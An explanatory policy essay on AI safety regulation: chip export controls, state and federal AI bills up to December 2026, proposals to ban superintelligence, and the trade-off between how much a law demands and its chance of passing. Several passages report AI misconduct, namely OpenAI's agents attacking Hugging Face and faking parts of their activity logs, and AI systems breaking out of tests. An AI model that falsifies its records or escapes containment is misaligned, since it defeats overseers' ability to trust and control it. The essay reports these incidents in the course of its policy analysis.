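In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The data limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered China the A800, which had the same computing power as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered a more powerful version, the H800. Both chips lawfully avoided the licence requirement. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on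 about 2,000 H800s.

A year later, the government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the rest of the rule. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, but this time it had to make the chip about 85% less powerful in computing terms than its best chip at the time. The H20 was still good at running finished models because it had fast memory, which the rule didn't restrict. The stricter threshold didn't end avoidance, but it made avoidance require a much larger sacrifice, which Japan's weight thresholds for cars had failed to do.

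When firms lose a lawful way around a rule, smuggling becomes more profitable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. There is no similar estimate for 2022, so nobody can say how much smuggling the tighter rule added. Analysts thought that Nvidia lawfully sold China roughly a million H20 chips in 2024, so smuggling probably replaced only part of the computing power that China would have bought without the limits, which would make the result a shortfall.

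The problem has continued. In December 2026, congressional committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he hadn't known about it. The government has retreated from the strictest version of the policy. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

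### Three bills in Congress

Federal proposals grew stricter during 2026. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act was released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode the states. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then backed the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and included independent audits and incident reporting. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), this bill also aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones.

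In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. This is one commentator's reading, though many safety advocates also criticised the draft. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and funded a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards, so we can't infer how much regulation a company will accept from its general support for regulation.

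By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals before it. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
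| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to outsiders, limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest bill, and Hashim and colleagues point out that its limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican has signed on. Obernolte helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but hasn't formally joined the revised version. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The delay gives companies time to adapt, which helped in several of the pollution cases, but AI models may change a great deal by then.

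### How much did strictness matter?

California's strict bill failed and its milder one passed, and New York's bill became law after Hochul weakened it. These results are consistent with the case for asking for less, but the politics of AI changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that it is hard to tell how much strictness contributed to any of them.

OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, when governments were first taking an interest, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, although SB 53 required far less than a licence would have. In 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The law was no milder by then, but OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and legislators were asking why the state had no power to demand a report.

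The White House also changed its attitude. Bullock dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had dismissed the national security risks and tried to override state safety laws. A bill like the SAFE AI Act would probably have made no progress in 2025, and SB 1047 might well have become law if Newsom had considered it after the attack on Hugging Face.

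Comparing proposals from the same period partly avoids this problem. In 2025, New York proposed stricter rules than California and ended up with slightly stricter ones. In December 2026, the strictest of the three federal proposals was the one with a Republican supporter. Neither comparison suggests that a stricter bill always achieves less, but one legislator's support is very little evidence, and none of the federal proposals has faced a vote.

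We know even less about how developers would behave under a demanding law. SB 1047 never took effect, and New York's law hasn't yet. Europe's safety rules come closest to a demanding law in effect, but the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The disputes over compliance so far concern SB 53. Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking promises that it wrote itself under that law.

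## How ambitious should AI safety demands be?

Campaigners and legislators have to decide how much to ask of AI developers without knowing how developers would behave under a demanding law, or whether such a law could pass. Proposals that would reduce risk by more usually have a smaller chance of adoption. Some writers on AI governance call this the usefulness-feasibility trade-off, where usefulness is how much a proposal would reduce risk if adopted and feasibility is its chance of adoption.

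A developer might accept either of two safety standards. Under the first, outsiders audit the company every quarter, and it can't start a large training run without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the second, the company designs its own audits and reports whatever its staff consider dangerous. Most companies would prefer the second standard, but it would do less good.

The trade-off has exceptions. Developers don't want thieves to steal their models, so better cybersecurity can be both useful and fairly easy to get. A clear argument that a measure works can also make it more feasible, because some people who run AI companies worry about catastrophes too.

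The same writers worry that weak standards crowd out strong ones. If several organisations each propose a standard, developers will tend to pick the least demanding, as many timber companies did with forest labels. Once they have adopted it, they may face less pressure to do more.

### A worked example

Suppose a group can run only one campaign. A weak law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and has a 60% chance of passing, so campaigning for it would cut the risk by 3 points on average. A strong law would cut the risk by 40 points but has only a 5% chance of passing, so the average cut would be 2 points. On these numbers, the group should ask for the weak law.

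But legislators who reject the strong law may pass the weak one as a compromise. If they always did, the strong campaign would be worth 6.75 points. It beats the weak campaign if legislators who reject the strong law pass the weak one more than about 21% of the time. The strong campaign could therefore cut the weak law's chances by almost two-thirds and still be the better choice.

California and New York both ended up with milder laws after their legislatures passed strict bills, so strict demands can lead to compromise. But these are two of the best-known cases, and few people remember the strict bills that failed without producing any law. A failed demand can also make a milder rule harder to get, as when Congress restricted seat-belt buzzers along with the interlock.

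| Assumption | Weak campaign | Strong campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A failed strong campaign leaves nothing | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A failed strong campaign yields the weak law half the time | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Three weak campaigns cost as much as one strong campaign, and their effects add up | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Only the strong law reduces the risk at all | 0 | 2.0 |

The third row favours working step by step. If the group can win several small measures with the resources needed for one big campaign, and each measure removes a separate 5 points, then even a strong campaign that always ended in a compromise would be worth less than three weak ones. Small measures might add up this way for risks such as cyberattacks, where each extra safeguard stops some attackers.

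The last row reflects a different view of the danger. Someone who thinks any company building superintelligent AI with current methods will lose control of it may expect audits and incident reports to make almost no difference. With these chances of passing, the strong campaign is better whenever the weak law would cut the risk by less than 3.3 points, even if a failed strong campaign produces no law at all.

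The example may also overestimate a weak law's chance of passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. If the weak law's chance of passing is below 40%, asking for less has no advantage in this example.

However, the 40-point figure assumes that developers obey the strong law. If they evade or avoid half of what it requires, and the benefit falls by half, the strong campaign is worth only 1.0. A failed campaign would then have to produce the weak law about 42% of the time to justify asking for the strong law.

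### Taking what is on offer

Salib made one of the best arguments for accepting an achievable law when he defended New York's original bill in 2025. No American law then dealt specifically with catastrophic risks from AI. Other states could copy a reasonable first law, and Congress could still override state laws if they became a confusing patchwork, so passing one ruled out few later options. Rejecting the bill meant waiting, and language models had taken only four years to go from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers".

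Salib's forecast that there would be no federal action on AI safety for years was less accurate, since Congress had three serious bills before it within eighteen months. None has passed, so anyone who had rejected state laws to wait for Congress would still have no AI safety law.

A weak law can also make a strong one easier to pass or enforce. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) lists several ways. Incident reports and whistleblower protections could expose dangerous behaviour that persuades governments to act. An agency that already monitors developers and their computing hardware would be better prepared to enforce a limit on what they build.

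Karnofsky's rule that goals should be "ambitious but achievable" also supports small steps. But he devised it for a single company, which can't bind its rivals as a law can.

### Asking for a ban

Dickens supports weak laws but would rather spend effort on strong ones, and ultimately wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe. He thinks that weak laws are unlikely to prevent human extinction on their own, and that there may not be time to build up to stronger ones. Campaigning for a weak law uses time and money that could go towards a strong one, but endorsing one takes almost none of either, so he sees no conflict in a group that wants a ban also endorsing California's SB 53. He says the arguments for his view are far from definitive.

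People who agree on little else have supported a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included conservative commentators, a former chairman of the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and a papal adviser.

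In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter version. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

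Sanders argues that companies that admit they are losing control of their products shouldn't be free to make them more powerful. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Someone who believes that has little reason to prefer a law that makes companies publish their safety plans.

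Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban models with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, this might outlaw models that companies already have, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. A developer facing dissolution would also have a strong incentive to decide that its model fell just short of the bill's definition. Karnofsky felt similar pressure at Anthropic, even though crossing a threshold there would have meant only a pause.

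Other opponents object to pausing in the United States without an agreement that binds China. Under the bill, the government would have to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect with or without them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### Can a weak law block a strong one?

Weak laws can crowd out strong ones in two ways. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and move on, or the weak law may legally prevent anyone from passing a stronger one.

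Clauses that override state law show the legal risk. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak national standard can work like a moratorium if it stops states from protecting their residents. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 raised this concern. Hashim explains that it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI without ever allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The department would have needed a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and the bill required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but didn't mention the harm of releasing it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the override language.

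None of the three serious bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift. Dropping an override clause may lose some votes, but it removes the most direct way for a weak federal law to do harm.

Complacency is harder to measure, but one poll gives a hint of it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters about local data centres. 57% preferred a ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Moderate rules can evidently reduce support for a ban. But respondents were choosing between hypothetical policies, so the poll can't show whether voters lose interest after a real law passes.

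California's SB 53, however, didn't stop OpenAI from later asking for a stricter version, or members of Congress from proposing much more demanding bills. These proposals followed a series of dangerous incidents, and without those incidents SB 53 might have satisfied everyone.

A weak law may still be worth having even if it reduces the chance of a strong one. The weak law in the earlier example cuts the risk by 5 points. Suppose that without it, a strong law that cuts the risk by 40 points would have a 20% chance of passing later, for an expected cut of 8 points. If the weak law passes first, a later strong law would add 35 points to the 5 already gained. The weak law then does more harm than good only if it lowers the strong law's chance of passing from 20% to below about 9%.

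### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Some activists propose that radical groups demand a ban to make a licensing law look reasonable, and that moderate groups then negotiate that law. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might help moderates in this way, or it might damage the whole movement's reputation.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers separately varied the first group's goals and tactics. In an experiment on climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in vehicles and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either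 held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Reading about radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the effect was small, and it was about the same size in an experiment on animal rights. If you randomly picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

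Radical goals made no significant difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. This result is the more relevant one for AI policy, because Sanders and Casar are pursuing a drastic goal through an ordinary bill. The experiments offer no good evidence that their proposal will make milder bills more popular, although a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. Radical goals did reduce support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's average support was 4.46 with moderate goals and 2.53 with radical ones.

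Simpson and colleagues note that their design favours a contrast between the groups, because participants read about one right after the other. In real politics, opponents often try to convince the public that a movement's moderates and radicals are the same people. *The Radical Flank* reports two further experiments, on a British university's catering and on American protests against fracking. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the catering experiment but did not clearly do so in the fracking experiment, where it reduced support for the radicals.

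Radical tactics can also hurt the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments that blocking traffic, damaging property and similar actions made people less supportive of the cause. Simpson and colleagues did not find that radical tactics reduced support for climate or animal welfare measures in general. Neither result gives groups seeking a ban on superintelligence a reason to go beyond peaceful campaigning.

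### Asking for too much first, or too little

Psychologists have also studied what happens when the same person makes two requests. In the door-in-the-face technique, you make a large request that you expect to be refused, then ask for what you really want. In a 1975 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked 72 students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Students agreed much more often if they had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. Decades later, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the study for *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as Genschow writes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

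The average effect across many studies is much smaller. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) combined 35 years of research and found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and getting people to say yes, roughly equivalent to raising agreement from 44% to 56%. The correlation with people actually doing what they had agreed to was only 0.052, which could be due to chance. A technique that gets people to agree but not to act would be of little use to AI campaigners, since companies have already made many promises.

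The foot-in-the-door technique works in the opposite direction, starting with a small request in the hope that people will later agree to a larger one. It resembles the argument that a weak AI law will lead to a strong one. The most rigorous relevant work Dickens found was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which had mixed results. In some studies, the small request made people less likely to accept the larger one. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, another meta-analysis, compared the two techniques and found small effects for both, with correlations of 0.17 for starting small and 0.15 for starting big. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the mixed results to several psychological processes. For instance, a person who has agreed once may want to be consistent but may also resent being pushed.

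Both techniques probably work less well on legislatures than on students on a campus. Starting big worked only when the second request followed quickly, while California took a year to move from SB 1047 to SB 53. Psychologists usually explain the effect by saying that people feel they should return a concession. That feeling should be weaker under a division of labour, where one group asks for a ban and a different group asks for audits. Legislators also have staff, lobbyists and party leaders to advise them, and they negotiate often enough to recognise an inflated opening demand.

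Companies are even less like the subjects of the experiments. A developer's lawyers can work out what each version of a bill would cost and won't feel grateful that the first draft was worse. Bargaining might still produce a similar result, because sponsors who ask for more at first have more to concede. The sponsors of the California and New York laws each gave up 90% of the maximum fine. But if opponents expect this, they may demand larger concessions.

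Experiments on public opinion are less relevant. Legislators care what voters think, so a small change in opinion can matter in a close vote. But to change public opinion, the technique would have to work on millions of people who pay little attention to AI bills, at least until an incident puts AI in the news.

### Feasibility can change quickly

The worked example gave the strong law a fixed 5% chance of passing, but in practice a law's chances can change. In June 2026, the leading draft in Congress would have overridden state laws. In December, after months in which AI systems had repeatedly broken out of tests and staff had warned of disaster, Congress had three stricter bills that left state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues also expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. President Trump remains an obstacle to a ban. He told the United Nations in September that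 "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

Public opinion has also moved, though less dramatically. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after improving for two years, so opinion can also reverse.

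Polls about a ban seem to contradict each other until one looks at the questions.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% for a ban |
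| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% to 25% in support |

The polls that found 21% support for a ban in June and 68% in September asked different questions, so they don't show that support tripled. In June, the AI Policy Institute made people choose between strict standards and a ban on any AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. In September, Data for Progress simply asked whether people supported a particular proposal, which would permanently prohibit only superintelligence.

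Voters therefore don't seem to find a superintelligence ban very radical. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 63% of Republicans supported it in the September poll. In June, 82% of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But most people prefer a moderate law when one is available. The main obstacles to a ban are legislators, companies and the president. Common Dreams notes that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced a bill with purely voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

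It may be worth preparing a strong law that has little chance of passing now if a crisis could suddenly make it popular. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an alarming incident that raises the strong law's chance of passing from 5% to 50% and makes the weak law certain to pass. Averaged over the cases with and without an incident, the strong campaign is worth 6.5 points and the weak one 3.5. The strong campaign has this advantage only if somebody has drafted the law beforehand and the incident is bad enough to change minds but leaves time to act.

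### How much time is there?

Salib and Dickens both argue from the speed of AI progress. Salib thinks there is no time to wait for a better law, Dickens thinks there is no time to work up gradually to a strong one, and both could be right.

The calculation in the worked example also depends on how much time is left. Suppose campaigners can try again every year, with the same chance of success each time, until AI becomes so advanced that a new law would come too late. For simplicity, this assumes that a law gives its full benefit if it passes before then.

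| Years available | Value of campaigning for the weak law | Value of campaigning for the strong law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 16.1 |

With only a year or two, the weak law is the better choice because it is likely to pass in time. With ten years, a patient campaign for the strong law is worth more than three times as much. So the belief that superintelligence is close doesn't by itself justify demanding a ban at once. The demand is still justified if weak laws do almost nothing against the risk its supporters fear, or if incidents are about to make a ban much more feasible.

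The table also counts a law from the day it passes, but laws take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, so campaigners with three years would have to win in the first 18 months to get any benefit from those measures. Staged plans have the same problem. If each step from reporting to audits to licensing takes two years, licensing arrives after six years.

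### Designs that may ease the trade-off

A bill's feasibility depends on more than how much it demands. In other industries, five conditions, including independent measurement and time to adapt, helped some demanding rules succeed. Legislators could build several of these conditions into an AI law, but each would give up some safety to make the law more feasible.

Legislators could require measurement first and set limits later. The original FRONTIER Act relied on audits and reports, with duties that increased with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance. Audits helped in Gujarat once factories stopped choosing their own auditors, but those factories already had a legal limit to meet. If an AI law sets no standards, an auditor who finds a dangerous model can only report it.

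Whether it is worth starting with a measurement law depends on what follows it. Suppose a measurement law has the same 60% chance of passing as the weak law but directly cuts the risk by only 2 points. To be worth as much as the weak law, it would have to raise the chance of a later strong law by 7.5 percentage points. Audits might do that by revealing frightening problems. But they might also falsely reassure people, since experts still disagree about what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe.

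Phased rules start mild and tighten on dates set in advance. Employers complied better with minimum wage increases when they could anticipate them, and carmakers needed several extra years to meet the 1970 limits. The drawback is the harm that occurs during the wait. If an 18-month delay removes a quarter of the strong law's 40 points, it only has to raise the law's chance of passing from 5% to at least 6.7% to be worth accepting. But a delay also gives companies time to lobby for another one, as happened with car rules in Europe and California. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders would reduce the harm during the wait.

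Penalties that grow with the violation would keep a reluctant developer working on safety even if it couldn't meet the full standard. But as the earlier worked example showed, they can produce less safety than a flat penalty when the standard is moderate. This is a serious drawback where falling just short of the standard is as bad as failing completely, as when security stops nine out of ten thieves but the tenth steals the whole model.

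The penalty would also have to depend on which precautions a developer has skipped and how dangerous its model is, because a fine after a catastrophe would come too late. A legislature could combine the two types by setting graded fines for incomplete testing or weak security and banning the release of any model that the regulator has blocked. Nobody knows yet how to set a fair fine for each missing safeguard.

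A law could also make some duties conditional on what rivals do. Congress might require a pause only once China had agreed to one. That would answer the main objection to acting alone, but the duty would never take effect if China never agreed. A clause that relaxes existing duties when a rival is careless has a worse drawback, because the least careful developer anywhere would then set the standard for everyone.

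Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead. He points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by weakening rules may not last. But if rivals catch up within months, a country that pauses alone for a year could fall behind, and its pause would then protect people only from its own developers. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger against abandoning audits and security rules, which slow a developer only a little, than against making a long pause conditional on rivals pausing too.

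Conditional duties would do less damage if they could only become stricter. Developers would have to meet a fixed minimum whatever anyone else did, and stricter requirements would apply as more countries adopted them. Anthropic's current policy has roughly this structure. Under a law, a regulator would decide when rivals had done enough to trigger the stricter duties, so a developer couldn't avoid them by judging its competitors harshly. The regulator would need a way to check what companies in other countries were doing, or the stricter duties might never begin.
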